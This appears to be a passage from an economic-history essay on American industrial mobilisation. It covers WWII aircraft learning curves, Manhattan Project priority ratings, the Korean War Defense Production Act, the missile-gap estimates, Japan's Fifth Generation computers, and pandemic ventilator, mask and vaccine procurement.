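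Field blames shortages, hoarding, stop-and-start production and, above all, constant product changes. A plant learned to make the B-24 bomber more cheaply with each one it built. When it switched to the B-29, it lost much of that learning and costs jumped. The average B-29 cost about three times as much as a B-24. If it was worth three B-24s, the switch did no harm to productivity, but if it was worth only two, productivity fell by about a third. Because the government was the only buyer, there is no market price to determine which value is right.

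Ilzetzki (2023), in *Learning by Necessity*, studied only aircraft, but in far more detail. Aircraft makers had to send the Army Air Forces monthly reports, which included the hours of work that went into the last plane delivered that month. Ilzetzki digitised reports covering 61 plants and 83 models.

Older studies of the same industry had found that plants became faster as they made more planes. But officials gave the most orders to plants that were already efficient, so the orders may have been a result of the plants' speed rather than its cause. Ilzetzki addressed this problem by using changes in military strategy. When the air war required more bombers, bomber plants across the country got more orders, however efficient each one was. The study therefore predicted each plant's orders from production of the same type of aircraft at all the other plants.

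Each extra 1 per cent of demand raised a plant's productivity by about a third of 1 per cent within a year. Plants that were using their equipment most intensively at the start gained the most. Their labour productivity rose by 60 per cent more than that of less busy plants, and their total factor productivity by about twice as much. Some replaced near-handmade methods with production lines. Busy plants also subcontracted more work and were better at keeping absenteeism down.

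Ilzetzki and Field can both be right. Ilzetzki compared how plants making particular models improved relative to one another, a method that leaves out the cost of switching between models. Field thinks much of the loss occurred during those switches, but he also accepts that costs fell as plants gained experience with a product.

Ilzetzki's finding suggests that the output of the transformer factory in the first section might not be fixed. If orders surged, a plant that makes 100 transformers a year might find a way to make 110. But the aircraft plants raised their output in response to extra orders, and a priority rating only changes which order is filled first. Aircraft makers also had plenty of room to improve, since car makers could show them how to run a production line. Even at the peak in late 1942, the median aircraft plant was working at only 52 per cent of its capacity with full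 shifts around the clock, whereas a modern chip plant already runs day and night.

### What wartime research left behind

Wartime research did more for the peacetime economy than wartime production experience did. The Office of Scientific Research and Development, a new federal agency, paid universities and companies to work on radar, penicillin and many other projects. Gross and Sampat (2020), in *America, Jump-started*, traced the inventions it funded and found that the money helped create clusters of technology firms around the country, with more high-tech start-ups and jobs. These effects lasted until at least the 1970s. American invention as a whole also shifted permanently towards the technologies the office had funded.

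This fits quite well with Field's view. Knowing how to weld a Liberty ship, the standard wartime freighter, became nearly worthless once nobody wanted more of them, whereas engineers could use what they learned from radar in many other products. Rockoff, who largely agrees with Field, suggests that the war may also have made engineers and managers more confident about tackling hard problems, though he admits this is difficult to measure.

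The research office began work on atomic fission as one of dozens of programmes. Gross and Sampat observe in *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* that people who want to repeat the wartime success often cite the Manhattan Project, though the office would be the better model. But the bomb is the best wartime test of whether mobilisation can speed up the development of something nobody has made before.

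### Priority for the atomic bomb

The Manhattan Project had cost about $2 billion by the end of 1945, a little over 1 per cent of the value of the munitions the United States made between 1942 and 1944. Most of the money went on plants to produce fissile material, and less than a tenth on designing and building the weapons.

The atomic bomb project had a modest priority at first. The Manhattan District (1947), the Army organisation that ran it, recorded in its official history that the project received an AA-3 rating in July 1942, the same as other war construction. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had reserved the next two grades up for urgent programmes such as landing craft, aircraft and synthetic rubber. The ordinary rating helped keep the project secret, but it was too low to get some of the equipment in time.

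General Leslie Groves took command of the atomic bomb project in September 1942 and went to see Nelson at the War Production Board. By his later account, Groves brought a letter for Nelson to sign, granting him the highest priority. Nelson refused until Groves threatened to tell the president that the board would not cooperate. On 26 September the project gained the power to assign AAA, the highest rating, to any item it could not otherwise get in time. The board usually wanted a detailed justification for each AAA rating, but secrecy made that impossible, so it let the project's liaison officer in Washington authorise them and report each one within 24 hours.

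James Conant, the chemist and Harvard president who advised the project, considered the AAA rating one of the project's turning points, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *James B. Conant's Interview*. In early 1943, for example, the project urgently needed $5 million of equipment from General Electric, but 80 per cent of the company's orders were already rated AA-1, so the project could get the equipment on time only with a AAA rating.

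By March 1946 the Manhattan Project had used AAA ratings for about $77 million of goods, roughly 4 per cent of its spending. It could get a valve or a transformer ahead of other orders because most of its own orders, and most of the country's, had a lower rating.

At some factories, the Manhattan Project placed so many AAA orders that the rating no longer gave any one of them priority. By the spring of 1944 its contractors had placed more than 100 with the Thordarson Electric Company in Chicago, and each contractor insisted that its own job was the most important in the war. The managers did not know which order to fill first, so for about a year the Manhattan District scheduled practically everything the plant made.

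Priority ratings also failed when workers were scarce. Allis-Chalmers, a machinery maker, fell behind on pumps for one of the uranium plants, even after the government froze its production schedule and issued AAA ratings. In August 1944 officials ordered the company to move about 300 machinists from its main plant, which left fewer for the work there.

The project sometimes did better by not competing for scarce items. The magnets at another uranium plant needed so much copper that buying it would have disrupted the production of artillery shells, so the project borrowed about 14,700 tons of silver from the Treasury instead. When the laboratory at Los Alamos needed 70 machine tools in 1944, officers heard that the Navy was cancelling aircraft contracts at a factory on Long Island. They posted a man inside to stop anyone else taking the factory's tools and kept Army trucks ready to drive them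 west.

### What money could and could not hurry

In June 1942 the project's leaders told Roosevelt they saw four ways to make the explosive material. Three involved separating a rare form of uranium from the common one, and the fourth involved making plutonium in a reactor. Nobody knew which would work at full scale, and Conant's committee recommended trying them all. By that autumn, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, committing fully to all four looked very difficult, even with the project's priority. Groves demanded a decision by the end of the year. He and his advisers dropped one of the separation methods, the centrifuge, and built full-sized plants for the other three.

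Funding more than one route to fissile material improved the Manhattan Project's odds of having a bomb in time. If each route had an even chance of working in time, independent of the others, the chance of at least one success would rise from one in two with a single route to seven in eight with three. The uranium separation methods also turned out to work better together, because one plant could feed its partly enriched uranium to another.

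Money also let the project start building before the designs were finished. This saved months, but it was wasteful and complicated the paperwork for the Controlled Materials Plan, because officials often had to request emergency allotments of metal or return metal they no longer needed. The project could also afford spare capacity. When the first large plutonium reactor shut itself down soon after starting in September 1944, physicists worked out that one of its waste products was absorbing neutrons. The engineers could compensate by loading more fuel, because they had built about a third more fuel channels than the physicists had requested.

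Some problems, however, needed a discovery, which a AAA rating for steel could not provide. The project had planned a plutonium bomb that would work like a gun, firing one piece of plutonium into another. In 1944 scientists at Los Alamos measured the first plutonium from a reactor and found that it would begin to explode too early for this design. They had to turn to implosion, a much harder design that squeezes the plutonium from all sides with ordinary explosives. Earlier spending had helped them find the problem sooner, by paying for a small pilot reactor.

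So for new designs, premise 4 is more plausible when the basic science is known and there are several credible approaches to fund. It is much weaker when everyone needs the same idea and no one has had it yet.

### The German bomb

American scientists feared a German bomb partly because German chemists had discovered fission in 1938 and Germany had some of the world's best physicists. But in 1942 the German authorities concluded that a bomb would not be ready in time to affect the war, and kept only a small research programme.

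The Americans didn't know this for another two years. A team of soldiers and scientists called the Alsos mission followed the Allied armies across Europe to find out. In Strasbourg, in November 1944, its chief scientist, Samuel Goudsmit, read the papers of the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker and realised that Germany did not even have a working reactor. The Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project* (2010) concludes that the Germans were little nearer a bomb at the end of the war than at the beginning.

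Work on the American bomb continued. The United States was still fighting Japan, and the project's military overseers had discussed the Japanese fleet as a possible first target in May 1943. By the end of 1944 the huge plants were mostly finished, so stopping would have saved little of the project's money and left officials with no result to show Congress. Some officials also expected the bomb to strengthen the American position against the Soviet Union. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos when he learned there was no German bomb, and he seems to have been the only scientist to leave for that reason.

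In terms of Richardson's model, the atomic bomb project began as a reaction to a rival's weapons, though those weapons did not exist. The fear of Germany was reasonable in 1942, when underestimating its progress could have been catastrophic. By 1945 other motives were enough to keep the project going. An arms race can thus continue after the evidence for it is gone, as also happened with the missile gap of the late 1950s.

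### Korea and the first use of the DPA

North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, and Congress passed the DPA less than eleven weeks later. The original act went further than today's. It even let the president requisition equipment, as Bell recounts in *A Little-known Bill of Great National Significance*, an Army history.

Truman reported in 1951 that the government had placed more than $26 billion of military orders since the Korean War began and had over $58 billion more to place by June 1952. Suppliers had delivered only a small part of the total. The government was using the Defense Production Act to control steel, copper, aluminium and other materials and direct them to the uses it considered most important. In July 1951 it brought back the Controlled Materials Plan for the same three metals.

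Getting to that point took about a year in the Korean War, compared with three years in the Second World War. The new law is unlikely to be the main reason, since Congress had passed the first priority law by June 1940 and legal power was not the main thing missing in 1942. Landon-Lane and Rockoff found that Eberstadt's files on the original plan dealt almost entirely with staffing, because so few people who understood materials control would move to Washington. By 1950 many people had done the job before. A country that wants to mobilise quickly may therefore gain more from keeping trained officials than from keeping a law on the books.

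The government also wanted enough new capacity to rearm without causing shortages in civilian industry. American steelmaking capacity grew from about 100 million tons a year at the start of 1950 to about 117 million three years later, and annual aluminium production rose from roughly 0.7 to 1.25 million tons between 1950 and 1953. The government supported this expansion under Title III with loans and with promises to buy aluminium that producers could not sell elsewhere.

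It is hard to say how much of this growth Title III caused. A separate tax law also encouraged investment by letting companies write off new defence plants in five years. Civilian demand for steel and aluminium was booming too, so firms would surely have built some of the plants anyway. The case that the act caused growth is stronger for titanium, which hardly anyone had produced commercially before 1950, because the government both lent to the new producers and was their main customer.

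In April 1952 Truman seized the steel industry to prevent a strike, relying on his general powers as president rather than the Defense Production Act. The Supreme Court ruled the seizure unlawful on 2 June, and the steelworkers then struck for 53 days. Even customers with valid government allotments had to wait for steel. The government ended most of its controls on metals in 1953, the year of the armistice, but the new furnaces and smelters kept operating and sold to civilian customers.

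## The missile gap and the Fifth Generation computer project

The argument for mobilising to win a race depends on the government knowing roughly how far its rival has got. In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States in about half an hour. Six weeks later it launched Sputnik, the first satellite. For the next four years many Americans believed in a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, although the United States was ahead for most of that time. In the 1980s many Americans had similar fears about Japanese computers.

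### The estimates and the missiles

In late 1957 American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 ICBMs ready by the end of 1962, or a year earlier if it rushed. The table compares later estimates with the number of launchers that analysts eventually established. Its sources are *Closing the Missile Gap*, a CIA history (Parkinson and Potter, 1975); the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961); and the September 1961 estimate, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (Office of the Historian, 1961).

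| Estimate | Soviet ICBM launchers, mid-1961 | Soviet ICBM launchers, mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| February 1960, majority | 140–200 | 350–450 |
| February 1960, Air Force | 185 | 640 |
| August 1960, CIA | 150 | 400 |
| August 1960, Air Force | 200 | 700 |
| August 1960, Army and Navy | 50 | 200 |
| June 1961, majority | 50–100 | 150–300 |
| September 1961, majority | 10–25 (in September) | 75–125 |
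| September 1961, Air Force | about 50 | about 250 |
| Number later established | 4 | 91 |

Even the Army and Navy, which made the lowest estimates in 1960, expected the Soviet Union to have more than ten times as many launchers in the summer of 1961 as it actually had. The first American ICBM, the Atlas, was ready for use in September 1959, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*. The first Soviet ICBM went on duty four months later.

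### Why the estimates were too high

The figure of 500 was originally an estimate of Soviet bombers. At a Moscow air show in 1955, American attachés counted 28 Bison bombers flying past, and Air Force intelligence assumed that the Soviet Union had about twice as many. Analysts then estimated the bomber factory's floor space, assumed that it worked two shifts and that a second factory would follow, and arrived at about 500 long-range bombers by the early 1960s. This was also the number they thought the Soviet Union would need to destroy its American targets, as Fred Kaplan recounts in a chapter that Bird and Bird reprint in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*.

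Economists at the CIA checked the forecast of 500 Soviet bombers against the bombers' tail numbers and found numbers ending in 0 to 4 but none ending in 5 to 9. This suggested that the factory made bombers in batches of five, not ten as the Air Force had assumed. A small sample was enough to test this, because with batches of ten, each plane would have an even chance of a last digit of 5 or more, and the chance of seeing ten random planes without one would be about 1 in 1,000. The Air Force was still resisting this conclusion when Sputnik was launched. The agencies then dropped the bomber forecast and predicted 500 ICBMs, again without solid evidence.

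Later estimates rested on better evidence that was easy to misread. The United States could track Soviet missile tests by radar from Turkey. In November 1958 a panel of outside experts expected 20 to 30 more ICBM tests by the following July, but by August 1959 there had been only 15. The panel concluded that the Soviet Union was not running a crash programme, but still thought it might have 400 to 500 missiles by late 1962.

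Soviet leaders probably decided in about 1958 to field only a few of their first ICBM, the SS-6, and wait for a smaller missile. The SS-6 was good for launching satellites but poorly suited to war, because its supercooled fuel could not stay in the missile for long and it needed enormous support facilities. Analysts assumed that the Soviet Union would deploy the missile widely because it kept testing it.

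Roland Inlow, a CIA missile analyst, calculated that building a force of 500 missiles would take up to 500,000 construction workers, and nobody had seen any sign of such a workforce. But American U-2 spy planes had photographed only part of the Soviet Union, so the Air Force could answer that the missiles were somewhere else. Some officers at the Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bombers and missiles, suggested they were hidden in barn silos and medieval monasteries.

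Until January 1960, officials told Congress how many missiles the Soviet Union *could* build, and people compared that figure with the number the United States *planned* to build. When Defense Secretary Thomas Gates began reporting how many the Soviet Union would probably build, senators suspected him of changing the measure to make the missile gap disappear.

### Who gained

A large Soviet missile force was the Air Force's best argument for a large American one. The Army and Navy, which competed with the Air Force for money, produced lower estimates in 1960 that turned out to be nearer the truth. Each service's estimate supported its own case for funding, so an official who discounted all of them for self-interest would not have known which to believe.

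Convair, the company that made the Atlas, also stood to gain. In 1958 one of its executives, Thomas Lanphier, told Senator Stuart Symington that the CIA was undercounting Soviet missile tests. The CIA's director, Allen Dulles, had the claim investigated, and the investigators found nothing to support it. The CIA had counted six tests. Lanphier objected that a missile needed at least 20 tests to be reliable, so six could not be right if the Soviet Union was about to deploy 100 missiles. His reasoning was sound, but the forecast of 100 missiles was wrong.

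Symington hoped to run for president in 1960. John F. Kennedy, who did run, told voters that the Soviet Union would be ahead in missiles in the early 1960s. In *Of myths and missiles*, the historian Dwayne Day rejects the common story that officials kept Kennedy uninformed until he took office. Kennedy could still have believed in the gap, since the CIA itself was predicting 150 Soviet launchers for the next summer.

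The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the mistake by boasting of missiles he did not have. When his son asked him why at the time, he answered that "the important thing was that Americans believed in our power."

Secrecy made the error harder to catch. Strategists at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the Air Force, tested their conclusions by assuming 150 or 250 Soviet missiles, which seemed cautious next to the estimate of 500. After 1958 they received intelligence estimates only from the Air Force, so they did not know that some agencies expected just 50.

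In a 1968 talking paper, *History of the 'Missile Gap'*, the CIA maintained that its estimates had contributed to the crisis but had not caused it, and blamed the surge in Soviet missile and space tests. This is partly fair, because the Soviet Union had tested an ICBM first, and an analyst who dismissed the danger in 1957 would have been taking a large risk with very little information.

### What the photographs showed

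In May 1960 the Soviet Union shot down a U-2 on its way to photograph a suspected missile site, which ended U-2 flights over the country. That August the first successful Corona spy satellite brought back more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights combined. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and the British, reported that the missile gap was a hoax. Analysts could not rely on his word alone, but better photographs that summer supported it.

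By September the agencies had good coverage of more than half of the areas where ICBMs were most likely to be. The new launch sites had about eight launchers each, so a force of 200 would have needed 25 sites, and the photographs should have shown about a dozen. They showed five confirmed or possible sites, some still under construction. The agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The Air Force dissented and put the number at about 50.

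### What the top priority did

The United States gave its ICBM programme top priority two years before Sputnik. When the National Security Council (1955) discussed this in September 1955, Arthur Flemming, the official in charge of mobilisation, asked what "highest priority" meant. About 100 defence projects already had it, and another official put the number at 180. The council settled on "highest priority above all others". President Eisenhower refused to run a crash programme like the Manhattan Project.

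The new top rank soon filled up, as the A-1 rating had in the Second World War. The National Security Council's *Intercontinental Ballistic Missile (ICBM) and Intermediate Range Ballistic Missile (IRBM) Programs* (1960) records the changes. Medium-range missiles joined the ICBM within about three months. By January 1958 seven groups of programmes had priority "above all others", with a note that their order in the list did not indicate their relative priority. Officials sometimes removed programmes. In August 1959 the defense secretary, Neil McElroy, proposed removing two missiles, Thor and Jupiter, because they no longer needed special treatment, and adding the Minuteman, a newer ICBM. Boggs passed the proposal to the council in *Memorandum From Boggs to the NSC* (1959), and Eisenhower approved it that month.

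Priority seems to have helped the missile programmes mainly by securing money. *USAF's Missile Program*, a 1964 article in Air & Space Forces Magazine, credited the priority rating with guaranteeing funds before anyone had shown that the weapon would work. The government could therefore pay for two ICBMs, Atlas and Titan, in case one failed, as it had paid for several routes to the atomic bomb. Eisenhower doubted that more overtime would speed up the work. According to a record of a 1957 discussion held by ICAAD, he thought the bottleneck was "thinking out the problems".

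Project Mercury, which put the first Americans into space, began with an ordinary DO rating. By March 1959 it was short of equipment and materials, and the company building the capsule warned of delays. Eisenhower approved the higher DX rating in April. According to NASA's history of the project, in a section called *Brickbat Priority* after the rating's nickname, the prestige the rating brought with contractors and the armed forces probably mattered more than no longer having to seek the lowest bidder on every major item. Planners had hoped for a manned orbital flight in 1960 if they got the rating at once and had very good luck, but John Glenn did not make the flight until February 1962.

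Kennedy gave the Apollo moon programme the highest national priority, a DX rating, on 11 April 1962 in *National Security Action Memorandum No. 144* (1962), now held by the National Archives. The rating would not have been enough to build the rockets without the roughly $25 billion that Congress provided. Some of the old missile ratings have lasted for decades. Minuteman was still on the 2023 DX list from the Pentagon's contract management agency, DCMA, which also included three models of presidential helicopter.

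### What each side built

Eisenhower was sceptical of the missile gap but expanded the missile force. He raised the planned number of ICBM squadrons from 13 to 20 in December 1958 and to 27 in January 1960, the same month Gates told Congress there was no gap. He also increased the number of authorised Polaris submarines, which carried nuclear missiles, from 9 to 12.

The build-up continued after the photographs had shown that there was no missile gap. The Kennedy administration chose a force of about 1,000 Minuteman missiles, though the Strategic Air Command's chief had wanted ten times as many, according to Gresham. Desmond Ball's *Politics and Force Levels* (1980) explains the final number largely as the result of bargaining among the White House, the Pentagon and Congress. In Richardson's terms, much of the growth by then came from g, the arming a country would do regardless of its rival.

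In October 1961 the Pentagon announced that the United States was well ahead, and Khrushchev could no longer bluff. The following year he sent medium-range missiles to Cuba. The Soviet Union had hundreds of these, mostly within range of Europe, and from Cuba they could reach American cities. Historians disagree about how much he wanted to make up for his shortage of ICBMs and how much to protect Cuba.

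The Soviet Union had 105 to 120 operational ICBM launchers in October 1963, according to an estimate published by the Office of the Historian. By about 1970 it had more ICBMs than the United States. American superiority was probably one cause of this expansion, but not the only one. Even the September 1961 estimate assumed that Soviet leaders wanted several hundred ICBMs, and Penkovsky had warned that they would eventually have many.

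### Japan's Fifth Generation

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began a ten-year project to build "fifth generation" computers. The first four generations had used vacuum tubes, transistors, integrated circuits and then chips with many thousands of components. The fifth would be able to reason, and its designers hoped it would understand speech, translate languages and give expert advice.

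The project relied on logic programming, in which a programmer gives the computer facts and rules and lets it work out what follows. For example, given the facts that Anna is Ben's mother and Ben is Clara's father, and a rule defining grandmothers, it can infer that Anna is Clara's grandmother. Computers of the time could make perhaps 10,000 to 100,000 such inferences a second. The project aimed for 100 million to a billion by running many processors at once.

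By 1992, the government had spent a little over ¥50 billion, or more than $400 million. The researchers had built prototypes with up to 512 processors, which roughly reached the lower speed target. One of their programs helped settle some open problems in algebra. But ordinary computers had become much faster and cheaper in the meantime, and fast inference had not produced machines that could understand speech or hold a conversation. Japanese companies showed little interest in making the new computers. The ministry gave the software away to anyone who wanted it.

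Foreigners had good reasons to take the project seriously. Japanese companies had just overtaken American ones in memory chips, after a joint research project organised by the same ministry. In *The Fifth Generation* (1983), the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned that Japan might do the same in AI. But chip makers had known what a better memory chip would look like, whereas nobody knew how to make a computer understand ordinary language. Like the designers of the plutonium bomb in 1944, the Japanese researchers needed a new idea, which funding could not guarantee.

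### The American reply

In 1983 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which pays for risky military research, began the Strategic Computing Initiative, which spent about $1 billion over ten years. According to Alex Roland and Philip Shiman's history, *Strategic Computing* (2002), DARPA officials already wanted a large computing programme, and fear of Japan helped them sell it to Congress.

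DARPA planned to develop faster chips, parallel computers and AI software together, and to combine them in three military systems: a self-driving vehicle, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help admirals manage a fleet. In 1985 the vehicle followed about a kilometre of road at walking pace. Roland and Shiman conclude that the initiative never produced the machine intelligence it had promised, partly because its components did not mature together. The initiative did much more for parallel computing, which DARPA concentrated on after 1987 as it cut its AI funding.

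Some of the AI work was also useful. Carnegie Mellon University's self-driving vans, which began under the initiative, led to later research on driverless cars. Planning software that grew out of DARPA's work helped the military schedule transport for the Gulf War.

American computer companies formed the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC) at about the same time to share the cost of long-term research. They hired Bobby Ray Inman, a former deputy director of the CIA, to run MCC and based it in Austin, Texas. MCC produced some useful technology, but its members were often slow to turn research into products and increasingly wanted quick results. In 2000 they voted to close it.

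Antitrust law made joint research risky for rival companies, because a court might treat it as a conspiracy and award three times the damages. The National Cooperative Research Act of 1984 required courts to weigh a joint research venture's benefits against its harm to competition. It also limited damages to the actual loss if the companies had notified the government. Companies registered several hundred ventures over the next decade, though some would surely have gone ahead without the law. Unlike the voluntary agreements under Title VII of the Defense Production Act, these ventures did not need a government sponsor.

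### Whether the spending was worth it anyway

The money spent on these programmes also bought useful things. By 2004 the Atlas and the rockets based on it had made 576 launches, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Day of the Atlas*. In the early 1960s the armed forces and NASA bought nearly all the integrated circuits that American companies made, which helped the industry lower prices. Fear of a missile gap also helped pay for Corona, the satellite that disproved it. Corona was launched on Thor missiles, and its cover programme, Discoverer, had the highest priority from May 1959.

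To show that the mistaken belief in a missile gap did no harm, defenders would have to compare what the government bought with what it would have bought if it had known the truth. It would still have wanted spy satellites, and it would have had good reason to build Polaris submarines, because even a modest Soviet force could launch a surprise attack and the submarines could survive one. It is less likely to have needed 1,000 Minuteman missiles so soon. Strategic Computing was a cheaper mistake, and much of its research kept its value after Japan turned out not to be ahead.

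The more serious defence of the top-priority missile programmes is deterrence. The Naval History and Heritage Command credits them with the peaceful end of the Cuban missile crisis. American superiority may well have encouraged Khrushchev to back down, but it may also have been one of his reasons for sending the missiles. Any account that credits the programmes with ending the crisis should therefore include their possible part in causing it. The United States also had far more long-range bombers than the Soviet Union, and would have been a formidable opponent even with fewer missiles.

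### What follows for a race today

These cases show that a belief about a rival can lead to heavy spending and still be wrong for years, even when able people examine it. They do not show how often this happens, because they are famous for being mistakes. American analysts have also underestimated rivals. In 1949 the CIA thought the Soviet Union would most probably have an atomic bomb in 1953, but the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. In the mid-1960s American officials underestimated how many ICBMs the Soviet Union would build. Some fears were justified, such as the fear of Japanese memory chips.

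The United States may now be in a close race with China over AI, but only present evidence can settle whether it is. The missile gap suggests some questions to ask about that evidence, such as whether an estimate describes what the rival is doing or only what it could do, and whether anyone who disagrees has seen the same data. The government may also do best to spend first on better information, since Title VII lets it survey American factories but not foreign ones. In 1960 it needed a satellite to find out what the Soviet Union had built.

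## Vaccines, ventilators and masks in the pandemic

When COVID-19 spread across the United States in early 2020, the government could easily see which supplies it lacked. By March the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) had sent out most of the protective equipment in the national stockpile, and states were asking for millions more masks than American factories could supply. Federal agencies turned to the DPA, and by September 2021 they had placed 73 priority ratings on medical contracts and orders, according to *COVID-19* (2021), a December report from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress. Because auditors tracked so much of the spending, the pandemic is the best-documented modern test of premise 4, that using the act adds output or speed.

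### Ventilators

In March 2020 the US Strategic National Stockpile had about 16,660 ventilators ready to ship, and officials feared they would run out. President Trump at first resisted using the Defense Production Act, but at the end of the month he promised 100,000 new ventilators within 100 days.

GAO's *Defense Production Act* (2020) lists nine rated ventilator contracts, worth $2.34 billion, for 180,906 machines. HHS signed seven of them between 7 and 14 April. The HHS inspector general's *HHS Did Not Fully Comply With Federal Requirements* uses a different list and counts ten contracts, worth nearly $2.9 billion, for about 198,000 ventilators.

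The table shows three of the biggest orders. The delivery figures come from the Los Angeles Times' *Trump administration cancels ventilator orders, saying stockpile is full* (2020) and MD+DI's *HHS Ends Ventilator Contract with Philips* (2020). The prices include accessories.

| Supplier | Contract ($ million) | Ventilators ordered | Delivered or finished by 1 September 2020 | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
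| General Electric with Ford | 336 | 50,000 | 50,000 | $6,700 |
| General Motors with Ventec | 489 | 30,000 | 30,000 | $16,300 |
| Philips | 647 | 43,000 | 12,300 | $15,000 |

The General Motors contract was the first for ventilators to carry a priority rating. RT Magazine (2020) dates it to 8 April, while GAO lists it under 4 May at $476 million. The company finished 30,000 ventilators less than five months after the earlier date. Trump had ordered General Motors on 27 March to accept a federal contract, but by then the company was already preparing to build a machine designed by Ventec, a small ventilator maker. The pandemic had also left it with spare factory space and workers. The two partnerships with car makers accounted for nearly 80,000 of the ventilators on rated contracts, or 44 per cent.

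No audit has separated the effect of the rating from that of the money. The rating would have helped Ventec get parts, but a half-billion-dollar order would have got most suppliers' attention anyway.

The new machines arrived in large numbers in early summer. By then, doctors were using ventilators only for the most seriously ill patients, because so many people put on them had died. On 1 September the stockpile held nearly 120,000 ventilators, and HHS declared it full. The government cancelled orders for 38,000 ventilators from Hamilton and Vyaire and the last 30,700 from Philips, together about a third of all it had ordered.

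Ordering more ventilators than the expected need made sense in late March 2020, when nobody knew that treatment would change. A shortage would have killed people, whereas a surplus only cost money. It is harder to justify ordering about twice the need that experts were predicting by May, or paying so much for some of the ventilators. In 2019 Philips had agreed to supply 10,000 basic emergency ventilators for about $3,280 each. Its 2020 contract was for a more complicated hospital model at more than four times the price. The inspector general found that HHS had monitored its contractors too loosely to tell whether the spending was reasonable.

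### Masks

The shortage of N95 respirators, close-fitting masks that filter out at least 95 per cent of airborne particles, lasted much longer. HHS and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) placed 12 rated contracts and orders for about 889 million N95s and similar masks, starting with 3M on 26 March 2020. The masks cost $624 million, or about 70 cents each.

American factories were making about 46 million N95s a month that March. At that rate, they would have needed 19 months to fill the government's orders, even if they had sold to no one else. By 10 September FEMA had received 166.5 million respirators, the number 3M had agreed in April to import, mainly from its factory in China. FEMA still had requests from states and other governments for 2.7 million medical N95s, and did not expect supply to catch up with demand until January 2021.

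Manufacturers needed new machines to make more masks. Between 15 April and 8 May 2020, the government agreed to put $279 million into five expansion projects at four companies. By about May 2021, American production had reached 281 million N95s a month, six times the level of March 2020 and more than the country was thought to need.

The four federal projects that GAO could match to higher output added a little over 50 million masks a month, just over a fifth of that increase. Manufacturers' own investments also contributed, though the government's huge orders surely made those investments less risky. GAO interviewed six companies that had received federal money to expand production of medical supplies. Five said they had expanded faster because of it, and three said they would not have made the investment otherwise. The sample is small, and firms that received public money have a reason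 to speak well of it, but the answers are at least mixed enough to be believable.

Most of this factory funding did not depend on the DPA. By September 2021 the government had put about $3.1 billion into 60 projects to expand production of medical supplies, and only six of them, worth about $200 million, used Title III. The other 54 used money that Congress had given HHS for the pandemic, so Title III was less useful than it would have been as the only source of money for factories.

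Before the pandemic, American companies made most of the N95s the country used, largely for construction and mining, so they could switch to hospital customers and add production lines. But almost nobody in the United States made nitrile gloves. Government agencies began ten projects for gloves and their raw materials between May and September 2021, and expected them to add about 1.5 billion gloves a month, but not until September 2024.

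### Slow starts and closed borders

Experience mattered at least as much as legal power in 2020, as it had in 1950, and inexperience caused some of the delay. Only three of 20 HHS contracting officers had used Title I before. In 2019 officials from HHS, FEMA, the Pentagon and the White House had rehearsed their response to a pandemic and found that they did not know how the act applied to medical shortages. HHS recommended changes but had not made them when the pandemic began.

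FEMA also used the allocation power, issuing an order on 10 April 2020 to keep certain masks and gloves from leaving the country. 3M had already warned that if the United States stopped exports, other countries would probably do the same, and Americans could end up with fewer masks. The objection was serious because many of FEMA's own masks were coming from China. FEMA published exemptions on 21 April, including one for shipments to Canada and Mexico.

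A voluntary agreement under Title VII took longer to set up. FEMA established one with manufacturers and distributors in August, five months into the emergency, and published a plan for protective equipment in December.

### Why the vaccines came so quickly

On 15 May 2020 the US government announced Operation Warp Speed, a partnership between HHS and the Pentagon. Its goal was 300 million doses of COVID-19 vaccine, with the first available by January 2021. Vaccinations of Americans began on 14 December 2020, after the fastest vaccine development in history. Production was slower than planned at first. Companies had released 63.7 million doses by the end of January and 226 million by 29 March.

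People often credit this success to the DPA, but most of the time saved came from elsewhere.

Much of the science behind the vaccines was done before the pandemic. Pfizer and Moderna used messenger RNA (mRNA), which instructs the body's cells to make a harmless piece of the virus so that the immune system learns to recognise it. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, had awarded Moderna up to $24.6 million to work on this technology in 2013. All six companies in Operation Warp Speed told GAO that earlier work on the same type of vaccine had helped them. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) reports that one company already had more than ten animal safety studies and didn't need to repeat them.

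The companies also overlapped steps that they would normally take one after another. Every company that began large phase 3 trials, which test whether a vaccine works, did so before finishing its small phase 1 trials, which test initial safety. Before moving towards phase 3, one company reviewed its phase 2 results in three weeks, a task that might usually take six months.

Companies began large-scale manufacturing during the trials, so the doses of any vaccine that failed would have been worthless. The government took on much of that risk through agreements with six companies for an initial 600 million doses. The awards for development, manufacture and purchase came to an estimated $12.8 billion by November 2020. The government paid for several approaches at once, as it had with the atomic bomb.

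GAO's *COVID-19* (2021), an April audit of the contracts, describes two different deals. Moderna received $430 million for trials and other development work, and then a contract for 100 million doses at $12.25 each. The government paid Moderna for reaching milestones, whether or not the vaccine won approval. Moderna would earn another $3 a dose if regulators authorised the vaccine by the end of January 2021, which they did. Pfizer took no federal money for development. It agreed to sell 100 million doses at $19.50 each, and would receive nothing until regulators authorised the vaccine and Pfizer delivered the doses. Pfizer therefore carried the risk of failure but knew it would have a buyer if it succeeded.

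Regulators also saved time. In June 2020 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explained how companies could use data from similar vaccines. It authorised Pfizer's vaccine for emergency use on 11 December and Moderna's a week later, without waiting for full licensing. Both had been about 95 per cent effective in large trials.

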